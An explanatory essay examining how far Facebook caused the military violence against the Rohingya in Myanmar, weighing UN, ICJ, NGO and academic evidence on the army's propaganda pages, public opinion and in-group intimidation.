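# How far Facebook caused the violence against the Rohingya

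## What happened to the Rohingya, and who said that Facebook was a cause?

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people of Rakhine State, on Myanmar's western coast beside Bangladesh. In 2016 and 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh, in campaigns that it called clearance operations. In the same years hatred of the Rohingya spread widely on Facebook, which was the main way people in Myanmar used the internet. In 2018 UN investigators publicly linked the violence to the hatred on Facebook, and people have argued since about how strong the link is and what kind it is.

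### The Rohingya and the clearance operations

About a million Rohingya lived in Myanmar before 2017. They made up around a third of the population of Rakhine State, which is otherwise mostly Buddhist. Whitten-Woodring and colleagues, who studied Facebook and human rights in Myanmar, describe how the Rohingya gradually lost their legal standing. Many held citizenship papers after the country became independent in 1948. In the 1970s the government stopped issuing them new citizenship cards, and a 1982 law tied full citizenship to membership of officially recognised "national races", which do not include the Rohingya. In 2012 the government began calling them "Bengalis", in effect labelling them illegal residents from Bangladesh. People without citizenship faced discrimination in employment, benefits and education.

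That same year violence broke out between Rakhine Buddhists and Rohingya, first in June and again in October. It killed 192 people by the official count and displaced around 140,000, most of them Rohingya, many of whom have lived in camps ever since. Some of the scholars whom Whitten-Woodring and colleagues review link the worsening conflict to Myanmar's opening after decades of military rule. Zin argued in 2015 that democratization had left Buddhist groups, the government and the ethnic minorities to fend for themselves, which left the Rohingya without a political ally. Lee argued in 2016 that the new freedoms had allowed ultranationalist Buddhists to press their views on the government and the army. Any case that Facebook caused the later violence has to account for the political opening too, because mobile phones arrived within about three years of it.

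In October 2016 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked border police posts in northern Rakhine. The army's response drove about 87,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh over the following months. On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked again, hitting about thirty posts, and the army responded with a far larger campaign of killing, rape and burning. The best current figures come from the genocide case at the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide that cites the judgment by paragraph, reports that at least 10,000 people were killed, more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh during 2017, and about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed. El País' *Facebook, la herramienta clave del genocidio contra los rohinyás* (2026) puts the number displaced at about 725,000.

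The Gambia brought that case in 2019 under the Genocide Convention, and the Court ruled on 19 November 2026. By nine votes to six, it found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya of northern Rakhine, its first such finding against any state. It ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely, to investigate and punish those responsible, and to pay compensation in an amount to be set in later proceedings. The ruling is final and binding. But the Court can enforce it only by reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the decision unfair and a "great disappointment".

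The judges disagreed about intent. Myanmar had argued that it was fighting ARSA. The majority accepted that ARSA's attacks took place, but found much in the operations that counter-insurgency could not explain. Keitner (2026) points out in *Parsing the ICJ’s Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* that the majority inferred the intent to destroy the group from circumstantial evidence. The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the conduct. The law allows a finding of genocide only where no other reasonable explanation remains.

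The Court held that Myanmar broke its duty to prevent genocide because it did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks alongside its forces. This finding bears directly on the argument about Facebook. Because neighbours took part, what they had been reading and hearing could have affected the violence itself. If soldiers acting under orders had done all of the killing, the opinions of ordinary people would matter mainly as background.

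### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

For half a century, most people in Myanmar had little access to independent news. The military took power in 1962 and imposed one of the most restrictive media systems in the world. The government stopped censoring publications in advance only in 2012. Whitten-Woodring and colleagues report that less than 1% of the population had internet access that year.

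The high price of SIM cards had kept most people offline. Whitten-Woodring and colleagues say it fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds in 2012, and to about one dollar in 2014. Schissler, who has examined the case against Facebook in detail, says it fell from nearly $1,000 to the same final price. Phone ownership rose immediately, reaching 56% by 2015 on one estimate and passing 80% in 2016 on another. By 2016, over a quarter of the population was online.

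Most of these new users used only Facebook. This was partly because of zero-rating, an arrangement under which time on a chosen service does not count against a customer's data allowance, and partly because Facebook had few rivals. Viber and WhatsApp were popular for messages, but few people used Twitter or Instagram, and TikTok became prominent only in 2018 and 2019. One analysis that Schissler quotes compared Facebook in Myanmar to "Google, LinkedIn, Tinder, Tumblr, and Reddit, all in one". Facebook was also an important source of news.

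It is uncertain how many people in Myanmar used Facebook. Schissler found figures ranging from 35% to 85% of phone owners. If eight in ten people had a phone, that would be about 28% to 68% of the population. Only the low figure is close to the estimate that just over a quarter of the population was online in 2016. The high figures probably describe a narrower group or a later date. The number of accounts is not a reliable guide, since several sources note that Myanmar had more Facebook accounts than people. So "everyone was on Facebook" is roughly true only of people with internet access. On the lower estimates, most people in Myanmar could have heard Facebook rumours only through somebody else.

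### Four different claims

"Facebook caused the genocide" can mean several things, and the evidence needed for each is different. Two definitions help. A necessary cause is something without which the violence would not have happened. A contributing cause made the violence likelier, larger or harder to stop, though it might have happened anyway. With these in hand, four claims come apart:

1. The attacks would not have happened without Facebook. This makes Facebook a necessary cause.
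2. Facebook made the attacks likelier or larger. This makes it a contributing cause.
3. Facebook made the public readier to accept the attacks, whether or not that changed what the army did.
4. Facebook's ranking of posts, and not merely its existence, had one or more of these effects.

A person can consistently believe some of these claims and reject others. If the generals had settled on expulsion and would have carried it out whatever the public thought, Facebook might still have increased public support for them without changing the number of villages burned. Or if soldiers needed no encouragement but local civilians did, posts could have made the massacres larger in some places, even though the campaign would have taken place anyway.

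The claim about ranking also rests on a different counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been changed. The other three claims involve a comparison with a Myanmar that had no Facebook, or much less of it, while this one involves a comparison with a Myanmar that had the same users and posts but a feed that did not favour whatever drew the most reactions. Proof that hateful posts circulated in huge numbers would not settle the claim about ranking, because a chronological feed would have carried them too. A company may also bear a quite different degree of blame if its software picks out the worst posts to show more widely than if it only offers a service.

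### Who asserted what

The causal claim gets most of its authority from the UN Fact-Finding Mission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2017. Schissler calls the Mission the most influential single source linking content on Facebook to the violence. Its strongest phrase comes from a press briefing in March 2018, when its chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, and added that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook. He said it had "substantively contributed to the level of acrimony and dissension and conflict" among the public. Darusman was describing an effect on public feeling, which is the third claim on the list, and perhaps hinting that conflict grew as a result, but he did not say that the army would not have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook.

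Later writers have often dropped the second half of the remark. Schissler writes in summary that the Mission concluded that Facebook played a "significant", even "determining", role in the genocide. This combines "significant" from the written report with "determining" from the briefing, and applies both words to the killing.

The Mission's report of September 2018 was more careful. It described the role of social media as "significant" and Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and it criticised the company's response as slow and ineffective. The detailed findings, dated 17 September 2018, say more about cause and effect. The investigators had "no doubt" that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had significantly contributed to tension and to "a climate in which individuals and groups may become more receptive to incitement". But the Mission did not take a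 position on whether Facebook had made the violence more likely or larger. It wrote that the extent to which messages and rumours on Facebook had increased discrimination and violence "must be independently and thoroughly researched", so it apparently did not think it had already measured the effect. The Mission also regretted that Facebook could not supply country-specific data on the spread of hate speech, which any such study would need.

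Facebook had meanwhile commissioned an assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that advises companies on human rights. BSR reported in October 2018 that Facebook had become "a means for those seeking to spread hate and cause harm". It added that "posts have been linked to offline violence", which suggests that Facebook made violence more likely or larger. But a post could be "linked" to a riot because it led to the riot, or because people already planning the riot posted about it first.

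When the company published the assessment that November, it accepted that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to foment division and incite violence. This was an admission of negligence, which is serious, but the company did not say how many lives better moderation would have saved. Many accounts nevertheless treat it as a confession that Facebook caused the atrocities. The admission also fits the company's preferred picture, which PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022) describes as one of a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that moderated them inadequately. In that picture, Facebook was at fault for what it failed to remove, not for what its own software promoted.

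Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) criticized that omission, claiming that the company's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content which incited violence and hatred. It makes the claim about ranking more plainly than any other source here. By contrast, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026), a statement from the day before the ruling, blames platforms for "failing to prevent organized hate", which a platform could be guilty of without ranking content at all.

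The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) includes a section on a "Facebook military network" in its evidence on hate speech. In a post on the day of the ruling, Staschen (2026) quoted its statement that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya through the Facebook military network", and took this to show how central the company's role had been. But the statement describes the military as spreading the hatred and Facebook as the channel it used. The judges were deciding what Myanmar, the respondent, had done and with what intent. Meta, Facebook's owner, was not a party to the case.

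The International Court of Justice treated hate speech as one of several signs of genocidal intent. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) reports the Court's reasoning that anti-Rohingya discrimination and propaganda had portrayed the group "both as subhuman and as a violent threat", and so helped to create a climate suited to targeting it for destruction. This is close to the UN Mission's finding about public readiness, but it concerns the state's conduct, on and off Facebook. The summary at the head of LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) leaves out the climate and says that hate speech "contributed to genocidal acts", which is a claim about the violence itself. The Court also held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. Incitement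 is a narrower legal category than hate speech, so the vote does not show that propaganda had no effect on civilians. Still, it is a reason not to read the judgment as proof that posts caused them to kill.

Nobody in these sources claims that the attacks would not have happened without Facebook, though shorthand references to the case suggest it. By 2020 the journal *Survival* had published an article by Byman and Joshi titled "Preventing the Next Social-Media Genocide", and Schissler notes that the Myanmar case has become a template for explaining other conflicts and for arguments about newer technologies, including artificial intelligence. Even harsh critics of the company tend not to say that Facebook was necessary for the attacks when they explain their view in full. Pellicer (2026), in *El genocidio de los rohingyas que Facebook ayudó a amplificar*, accuses Facebook of distributing propaganda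 and feeding religious prejudice for years, but grants in the same passage that no algorithm took up a weapon or set fire to a village.

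## Would the army have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook?

In April 2018 US senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about his company's part in the violence. A week later a Washington think tank published a case for the defence, or at least for a lesser charge. The argument in New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* (2018) rests on five premises:

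1. The army had twice expelled Rohingya in huge numbers before Facebook existed.
2. The attacks of 2017 were a military campaign that commanders had planned, and not mob violence.
3. The worst of them took place in areas where Rohingya made up as much as 91% of the population, far from most of the people who were posting hatred.
4. State and private media spread the same propaganda offline.
5. The army answered neither to civilian leaders nor to public opinion.

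New America concludes that Facebook was another outlet for hatred that decades of authoritarian propaganda had created. It accepts that the company moderated badly and that hate speech on the platform helped the public to excuse and even praise the army's brutality. But it denies that Facebook's failures were "the key drivers of the main violence". Facebook could still have been a lesser cause, so the article clears the company of less than its title suggests.

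### Expulsions before Facebook

The Myanmar army can carry out an expulsion without a social network, and it did so twice before Facebook existed. A military campaign drove more than 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh in 1978, and another drove out nearly 250,000 in 1991–92. New America writes that soldiers killed, tortured and raped on a wide scale both times, as they did in 2017.

Facebook may still have made a difference in 2017. That year's campaign drove out about three times as many people as either of the earlier ones, and the earlier campaigns don't show whether some of the increase came from a public that Facebook had made more hostile. They also don't show whether, without Facebook, the army would have acted when it did or with as much public approval.

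The army's campaign of August 2017 drove out roughly eight times as many people as the one that began in October 2016, although Facebook dominated the country's internet in both years. This gives some reason to think that something other than Facebook explains the difference in scale. Much of the difference presumably came from what the commanders decided to do after ARSA's second and larger attack.

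The generals ruled alone during the expulsions of 1978 and 1991. By 2017 they shared power with an elected government and might have had more reason to court the public. But the constitution still reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving soldiers and left the army in control of the ministries of defence, home affairs and border affairs (Lee, 2019, *Extreme Speech in Myanmar*). It is hard to see how public disapproval could have stopped an operation in Rakhine.

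### What the army planned

In 2018, New America could offer little proof that the army had planned the attacks. Much better evidence came out later. *New evidence shows how Myanmar's military planned the Rohingya purge* (McPherson and Wa Lone, 2022) is a Reuters investigation that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo republished. It drew on official records that the nonprofit Commission for International Justice and Accountability had gathered for use in prosecutions.

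According to these records, the head of the army's Western Command met the chief of the border police and other officials in July 2017 to discuss operations in Rakhine. They agreed to send health workers into Rohingya villages to collect intelligence, and to hide the army's actions from the outside world. In August a commander and local administrators concluded that most Rohingya villages had been "trained for terrorism", and decided to demolish homes and mosques. Around the same time the border police chief told a group of nationalist monks that his forces and the army would carry out "area clearance". By the middle of August, before ARSA attacked on the 25th, the army had flown hundreds of troops into northern Rakhine, including men from two elite light infantry divisions.

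One of the records, three years older, shows that in 2014 a department under military control proposed a "national project" to push out Rohingya who wanted to avoid official inspection. It recommended a campaign like one in 1977 that had driven out hundreds of thousands of Muslims, apparently the same expulsion that New America dates to 1978. The proposal came at about the time when ordinary people in Myanmar were getting their first phones. Together with the earlier expulsions, this makes it likely that the army would have attacked the Rohingya at some point even without Facebook.

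The records contain no explicit order to kill or rape, but an army captain who later deserted told the reporters that senior commanders gave sensitive orders by phone. The reporters could not verify what people said in the closed meetings, though two former officials confirmed that such meetings took place. Survivors' accounts are also evidence of planning. The rights group Fortify Rights interviewed more than two hundred survivors, and the Council on Foreign Relations, summarising the results, wrote that they strongly suggest careful planning by the army and not just an outbreak of violence between ethnic groups.

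Still, the planned campaign made use of popular hatred. The 2014 document gave an important role to militias in villages of the officially recognised ethnic groups, and militias later took part in the operations. A police captain told Reuters that his superiors ordered him and his colleagues to burn villages, but UN investigators blamed the burning on local Rakhine residents as well as the security forces. In December 2017 a journalist, Moe Myint, saw the aftermath of an attack in which a Rakhine mob had torn down a mosque and burned Rohingya homes. Propaganda that reached these militias and residents could have added to the destruction.

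The premise about geography has a similar weakness. Where nine in ten people were Rohingya, there were few Buddhist neighbours whom Facebook posts could have incited, which is evidence that the massacres were not a riot that got out of hand. But the army brought in many of its men from elsewhere. New America shows that the people posting hatred were mostly far from the killing. It has no evidence about what soldiers saw on their phones, so it does not show that the killers had not read the posts.

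### The same propaganda in print

New America argues that hatred of the Rohingya also spread outside Facebook. It cites state and private outlets that called them "Bengali terrorists" during the clearance operations, and a 2016 article in a state-backed newspaper, the *Global New Light of Myanmar*, that indirectly called them "detestable human fleas".

Lee studied that newspaper more systematically. He counted the articles about Rakhine State in its English edition for the month before and the month after the attacks of 25 August 2017, and sorted them by main theme.

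| | 26 July–25 August | 26 August–25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the online archive | 294 | 345 |
| About Rakhine State | 36 (12%) | 124 (36%) |
| About security in Rakhine State | 25 | 117 |
| Front-page stories | 50 | 53 |
| Front-page stories about security in Rakhine State | 7 | 47 |

The first month's coverage is more revealing than the later increase, because any newspaper would have run more stories on Rakhine after 25 August. Rakhine has about 6% of Myanmar's people but had twice that share of the first month's articles, most of them about security, even though the army had been fighting several other ethnic minorities for decades. The content of the articles matters more than their number. In the second month, while more than 400,000 people fled, the newspaper ran headlines such as "Let Us Eradicate Extremist Terrorists, Destructive Elements Together!" and left out what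 the army was doing to the Rohingya.

Lee thinks this coverage gave people licence to say similar things. The authorities in Myanmar jail people for what they say, so people can use the state press as a guide to what is safe to say. On this account, the newspaper made respectable what nationalists then posted on Facebook, which makes it hard to divide the blame neatly between official media and Facebook.

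The study is also limited as evidence about offline propaganda. Lee studied the English edition, which partly serves diplomats and foreign businesses, and the Burmese edition is often similar but not identical. The newspaper also posted about half a dozen of its articles on Facebook every day. Lee analysed what the newspaper published but did not measure how it affected readers' beliefs.

New America goes further and says that without Facebook the same messages would still have reached millions, "perhaps just as quickly and effectively". It is plausible that they would have reached millions, because the state owned most television channels and radio stations, but the claim about speed and effectiveness is a guess. On Facebook the army could pretend to be somebody else, whereas everyone knew who published the state newspaper.

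### The army's own Facebook pages

In *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military*, Mozur (2018) described a covert Facebook campaign by the military that began about five years earlier. His account in The New York Times relied on five people who asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety, but Facebook confirmed many of the details. As many as 700 people worked on the campaign, in shifts, from bases near the capital. They set up news pages and fan pages for pop stars, models and other celebrities, and attracted followers with harmless material. Then they used the pages to spread false news and inflammatory posts, including sham photographs of corpses that they presented as victims of massacres by Rohingya. Other staff ran troll accounts, which shared the posts and stirred up arguments in the comments.

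Two of the sources said that in 2017 military intelligence sent warnings through Facebook Messenger that "jihad attacks" would happen around the anniversary of 11 September. It told Muslim groups instead that nationalist monks were organising protests against them. Facebook took down some of these messages at the time but did not investigate whether the army was behind them. It removed a set of army pages disguised as entertainment pages only in October 2018, after the newspaper had asked about them. *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar* (Douek, 2018) puts their combined following at about 1.35 million. Even if no one followed more than one page, the followers would be under 8% of the 18 million internet users Mozur reports, though sharing could have spread the posts much further.

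Stronger evidence came in March 2024 from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* covers 43 pages that Facebook had removed in August 2018, before Mozur's investigation. Facebook removed six of them over human rights abuses and 37 for hiding who ran them. The investigators examined posts from July to December 2017, a period that includes the 55 days before ARSA's August attacks, and found 10,485 items that met their definition of hate speech, or about 57 a day. These appeared on all six pages in the first group and 30 of the 37 in the second, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Many of the posts presented the Rohingya as terrorists, or as a threat to Burmese racial purity through their birth rate.

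The investigators also looked for signs that one organisation ran the pages. Many pages shared creators, administrators or editors, and the same material often appeared on several of them within minutes. Koumjian (2024), the head of the IIMM, adds in *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign and Myanmar Authorities’ Failure* that the pages regularly posted from IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) that the army also used. His office withheld several annexes to protect witnesses and future investigations, so outsiders cannot check all of the work, but the three kinds of link support one another and agree with what Mozur's sources had said.

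These findings can support both sceptics and critics of Facebook's role. A sceptic will say that the hatred came from the army, which also did the killing. The army had practised psychological warfare for decades, at one time to discredit BBC and Voice of America broadcasts, and without Facebook it would still have had its soldiers, its plans and the state press. A critic will answer that the army would hardly have put hundreds of people on this work for years if it had expected nothing in return. Facebook gave the army a large audience and a way to hide its identity, and did little to find out who was using them. Both can be right, because the sceptic is asking whether the attack would have happened at all and the critic is asking whether Facebook made it easier or worse.

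The campaign is evidence against New America's premise that the army was indifferent to public opinion. Researchers who followed it told The New York Times that it was meant to create fear that only the army's protection could relieve. But this doesn't show that the generals needed the public's permission to expel the Rohingya. They may have wanted public support for other reasons. The same staff spread hoaxes about Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader, which suggests that the campaign was partly meant to strengthen the generals against their elected rivals.

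The investigations prove that the army meant to spread hatred and could reach a great many people, but they don't measure how the posts affected anyone. The IIMM wrote only of a network with "the potential to reach an audience of millions". Its total also combines posts from before the attacks with posts from the months after they began. A post from October could have helped to excuse the August killings or keep the campaign going, but could not have started the campaign.

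The closest thing to a visible effect is a single post that, Koumjian says, drew over 200 comments from people who wanted the Rohingya dead or driven out of the country for good. It is hard to tell whether the post changed anyone's mind, because some of the commenters may already have held these views, and some may have been soldiers, who used troll accounts to write incendiary comments.

### If two thirds of the hatred came from the army

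Mozur also wrote on Twitter that researchers attributed about two thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar to the army. Douek points out that the army's posts may have encouraged other people to write their own, and that it is probably impossible to know how much of the remaining third would have appeared without them. If the estimate is right, the army's absence from Facebook would have reduced hate speech there by at least two thirds, and possibly by a good deal more.

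Without the army's campaign, Facebook would still have carried some anti-Muslim hate speech. *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar* (Fink, 2018) describes how Buddhist ultranationalists used the platform to stoke fear, make hateful views seem normal and facilitate violence. The best known of them, the monk Wirathu, clearly did not need the army to prompt him, since the junta had sentenced him to 25 years in prison for inciting religious hatred. After his release in 2012 he gained more than 500,000 followers on Facebook, according to Lee. But the records that McPherson and Wa Lone examined show military officials coordinating with ultranationalist monks, so it is difficult to separate even the monks' campaign from the army's.

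Douek's problem concerns Facebook without the army. It is even harder to estimate what would have happened in Myanmar without Facebook, because the army could have moved some of its propaganda to television and newspapers, while ordinary users would have lost their easiest way of passing it on. Nobody outside the company could observe the quantities needed to work out how much hatred would have remained and how many people it would have reached. TIME's *Could Facebook Have Helped Stop the Spread of Hate in Myanmar?* said in 2018 that Facebook's effect on the army's campaign was "impossible to quantify" for lack of data. The IIMM's work has since made it much clearer who was posting, but not what difference the posts made.

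## Did Facebook change what people believed, did or dared to say?

In 2018 three political scientists surveyed a representative sample of 4,280 people across Myanmar's 14 states and regions, and found that Facebook users were less intolerant than other people. They were testing the claim, made by many critics, that Facebook made the public intolerant and therefore readier to approve of what the army did.

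### Users and non-users

Samet, Arriola and Matanock asked people in Myanmar whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion, a standard measure of "social distance" between groups. Intolerance was high throughout the country, but highest among the people who were least online. Among Facebook users, those who used it more often were no more intolerant than the rest. The researchers published the full study in *Political Communication* in 2024 as "Facebook Usage and Outgroup Intolerance in Myanmar", and described it again in 2025 in *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*.

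This finding counts against the idea that Facebook was the main source of the hatred, because most people in Myanmar were offline and can't have picked up their intolerance directly from a platform they did not use. It also fits New America's view that mainstream opinion was already "deeply racist and exclusionary", so Facebook did not have to bring fringe opinions into the mainstream.

But Facebook could still have made its users less tolerant than they would otherwise have been. Samet and colleagues point out that users were younger, more urban and more educated than the general population, and that such people tend to be more tolerant anyway. This is a selection effect, a difference caused by who joins rather than by what the platform does to them. The blog post does not give the size of the gap in tolerance between users and non-users, or how much of it remains between those of the same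 age and education.

To take invented numbers, suppose a survey finds that 50% of Facebook users and 60% of non-users are intolerant. If only 40% of those users would have been intolerant without Facebook, then Facebook raised intolerance among them by ten points. The comparison doesn't show this increase because the users started out twenty points more tolerant than non-users. But the survey would find the same 50% and 60% if Facebook had changed nothing, or had made its users more tolerant.

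| Invented case | Users, without Facebook | Users, with Facebook | Non-users | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook raised intolerance | 40% | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Facebook changed nothing | 50% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Facebook lowered intolerance | 55% | 50% | 60% | −5 points |

The survey provides figures for the third and fourth columns but not the second. If users made up 30% of the population, in the first case Facebook would have raised intolerance nationwide from 54% to 57%. Even that assumes that users didn't pass on what they had read there to non-users. If they did, some of the non-users' intolerance came from Facebook too, and the comparison hides even more of Facebook's effect.

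The finding about heavy and light users partly avoids this problem, since both groups had joined Facebook. If Facebook had made people much more intolerant, heavy users should usually have been more intolerant than light users. But heavy users may have been more tolerant to begin with, and hours spent on Facebook are a poor measure of how much hate speech a person saw.

The researchers also surveyed people only once, after the attacks of 2017, so they can't show whether anyone's views had changed. Their questions, as they describe them, were about other ethnicities and religions in general. A Buddhist might accept a Christian colleague and still want the Rohingya gone, and someone who would refuse a Muslim son-in-law wouldn't necessarily approve of a massacre. The survey is therefore evidence against the idea that Facebook created Myanmar's intolerance, but much weaker evidence on whether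 Facebook hardened opinion against the Rohingya in particular.

For *Poison If You Don't Know How to Use It* (2020), Whitten-Woodring, Kleinberg and colleagues interviewed people about how they used Facebook. The interviewees used it for various reasons, looked at both domestic and international sources, and came across extreme speech among many other things. Most said they preferred sources that confirmed their views. This suggests that Facebook strengthened existing opinions more often than it changed them, though people are not always good judges of what has influenced them. Strengthening opinions could matter a good deal if it turned vague dislike into a willingness to act.

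A few people credit Facebook with changing minds. Fink cites a local official who thanked Facebook for giving him "true information" about the problems that Muslims caused, and who then acted on it by authorising measures against Muslims in his village. His account is more persuasive than most because he had never met a Muslim and so couldn't have based his opinion on experience, but he could have got the same ideas from monks or state newspapers.

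Mohamed Ayas, a Rohingya schoolteacher, told Amnesty International that his people had lived peacefully beside other groups until religious leaders and the government began spreading hate speech on Facebook. Every refugee Amnesty interviewed said things deteriorated most from 2012 onwards. Hardly anyone was online in 2012, so Facebook is very unlikely to have started the deterioration, though it may have helped to prolong it.

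### Rumours, riots and panic

In July 2014 a post went viral on Facebook claiming that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman. The monk Wirathu had spread the claim, and a crowd in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, went after the people accused. Two people died. *The Effect of Facebook's Content Moderation on Hate Crime in Myanmar* (Ja, 2023) reports that a police investigation then found the accusation completely false. According to an activists' timeline on Time.Graphics, the government shut down Facebook and called an emergency forum, so it evidently thought the platform was part of the problem.

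The evidence that a post contributed to violence is stronger for this riot than for the army's campaign. The accusation came before the riot, and the crowd went after the people it named. Because the crime had not happened, nobody could have witnessed it, so the rioters must have been acting on the rumour in some form. A riot also depends on many people hearing the same thing at about the same time, which Facebook makes much easier. An army's commanders choose its targets and assemble its men, and it is hard to identify a step in the Rakhine operation that depended on a post going viral.

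Still, rumours could start riots in Myanmar without Facebook. In 2012, reports that Muslim men had raped and murdered a Buddhist woman set off violence in Rakhine State. C4ADS's *Sticks and Stones* (2016) describes it as the worst sectarian violence in over 50 years. Rio, in *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence*, lists further riots in Meiktila and West Bago in 2013, before SIM cards became cheap. So Facebook may have affected how fast the Mandalay rumour travelled and how many people turned out, in a country that would have had such riots anyway. Somebody may also have wanted a riot and used the post as a pretext.

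It is impossible to tell from famous cases alone how much a post raised the risk of violence. People remember the post in Mandalay because two deaths followed it, but Facebook presumably carried many other false accusations against Muslims that led to no violence, and any estimate of the risk has to include those too.

The Messenger warnings of September 2017, which Mozur's sources traced to military intelligence, caused panic more than violence. Anyone who stayed at home on 11 September because of the supposed jihadist attack was reacting to the warning, directly or through a neighbour, since there was no actual plot. But the messages went out about two weeks after the army's main campaign had begun, so they can't explain why it began. At most they made people elsewhere in the country more inclined to see the army as their protector. They spread as private messages, so Facebook's ranking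 of posts played no part in their spread.

### Threats against "traitors"

Some people in Myanmar may have disliked what was happening to the Rohingya but become too frightened to say so. In a survey they would simply count as tolerant. Schissler (2024) argues in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* that research on Facebook has largely missed these people because it has looked almost entirely at speech about the victims. He instead examines posts in which nationalists called members of the majority traitors for trading with Rohingya, helping them or defending them. Schissler was among the activists who warned Facebook about such posts at the time, so he is not a detached observer.

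Schissler calls the practice in-group policing, which means punishing members of one's own group to make them keep a common line against outsiders. The argument comes from research on genocide. Besides hatred of the victims, mass killing needs the cooperation, or at least the silence, of many people who are indifferent or reluctant. Schissler notes that scholars have compared genocides with cases in which a genocide threatened but did not happen. They consistently find that the outcome depended partly on how far extremists had intimidated moderates on their own side.

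One of Schissler's examples is the punishment of people who sold food to Muslims. After the violence of 2012, monks at a large meeting in Sittwe, the capital of Rakhine State, called for the distribution of photographs of "national traitors" who supported the Rohingya. Enforcers beat people who had given or sold basic supplies to Muslims. They made some of them walk through busy areas wearing placards that read "I am a traitor", and photographs of this went up on Facebook. Schissler found similar posts from 2016–17, during the army's operations. One warned that people who wanted to support the "terrorist" Muslims "should shrink in fear".

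Hagiga Wahid's *Rakhine man called as “traitor” for selling rice to Muslims* describes one such punishment. A picture on Facebook showed a terrified taxi driver surrounded by monks, and some commenters called for strong action against him. A friend said the driver had been forced, at a monastery, to sign a promise never to associate with Muslims again.

The other example concerns aid workers. In February 2013 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said publicly that intimidation was its main difficulty in Rakhine, and mentioned pamphlets, letters and Facebook posts accusing it of favouring the Rohingya. Some months later a journalist reported that a significant number of aid workers were resigning after threats to them and their families appeared on Facebook pages. In 2014 a post showed a photograph of an aid worker and called him "a traitor to the nation". Reuters found that users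 had shared it 229 times. The resignations are the most useful evidence in Schissler's article because they are something people did, and they clearly harmed Rohingya who depended on aid.

A threat posted publicly on Facebook with someone's name and face can frighten more people than a threatening phone call, because it also shows others what may happen to them if they behave the same way. Schissler adds that people had to take these posts seriously because nationalist groups could usually act with impunity. One activist said that some of her close friends no longer dared to talk to her after strangers spread her photograph and movements on social media.

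Schissler concedes that nationalists would have policed their own side even if Facebook had not existed, or if the company had designed and run it differently. They also used text messages, pamphlets, sermons and loudspeakers on vehicles. The practice began before most people were online. In August 2012, *Myanmar moderates risk ire to calm sectarian rift* (Delamare, 2012) reported a social media backlash against Nay Phone Latt, a blogger and former political prisoner who had spoken out against hatred of the Rohingya. Schissler thinks Facebook added the ability to turn a threat into a public display that people all over the country could see.

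Schissler also uses the argument against the 2018 survey. He objects that Samet and colleagues treat widespread intolerance as a reason to doubt that Facebook contributed to the violence, without citing any research on what causes such violence. He notes that Meta's lawyers have made an argument similar to theirs. His objection is sound, though limited. Facebook users could have been more tolerant than their neighbours and still have done nothing for the Rohingya, if other users had shown them what happened to "traitors".

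But Schissler gives examples without measuring how common they were or how many people changed their behaviour because of them. In the cases from Rakhine, much of the punishment took place in the street or at a monastery, and a trader who had seen a neighbour beaten hardly needed Facebook to know that he could be punished too. Data on exposure would help. Schissler asks how many people Facebook showed the pictures of the pilloried men, and why its algorithms promoted such images. He also asks how often an ordinary user saw such posts, since a threat that people see every day may silence them more effectively than one they see once.

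Even with those figures, it would be hard to connect the silence to the generals' decisions, because they had little reason to fear moderate opinion. The argument is stronger for what happened locally. It became more dangerous for a Rakhine villager to sell rice to a Rohingya family, warn them of an attack or refuse to join a mob when doing so could get him called a traitor in front of the whole country.

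### What it would take to measure an effect

Researchers usually get round a selection effect by finding something that affects who receives a medium but is unrelated to how hostile people already are. Yanagizawa-Drott did this in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) for Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Rwanda's hills blocked the signal to some villages but not to others that were otherwise similar. Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people in each village the courts later prosecuted for taking part. He estimated that the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence.

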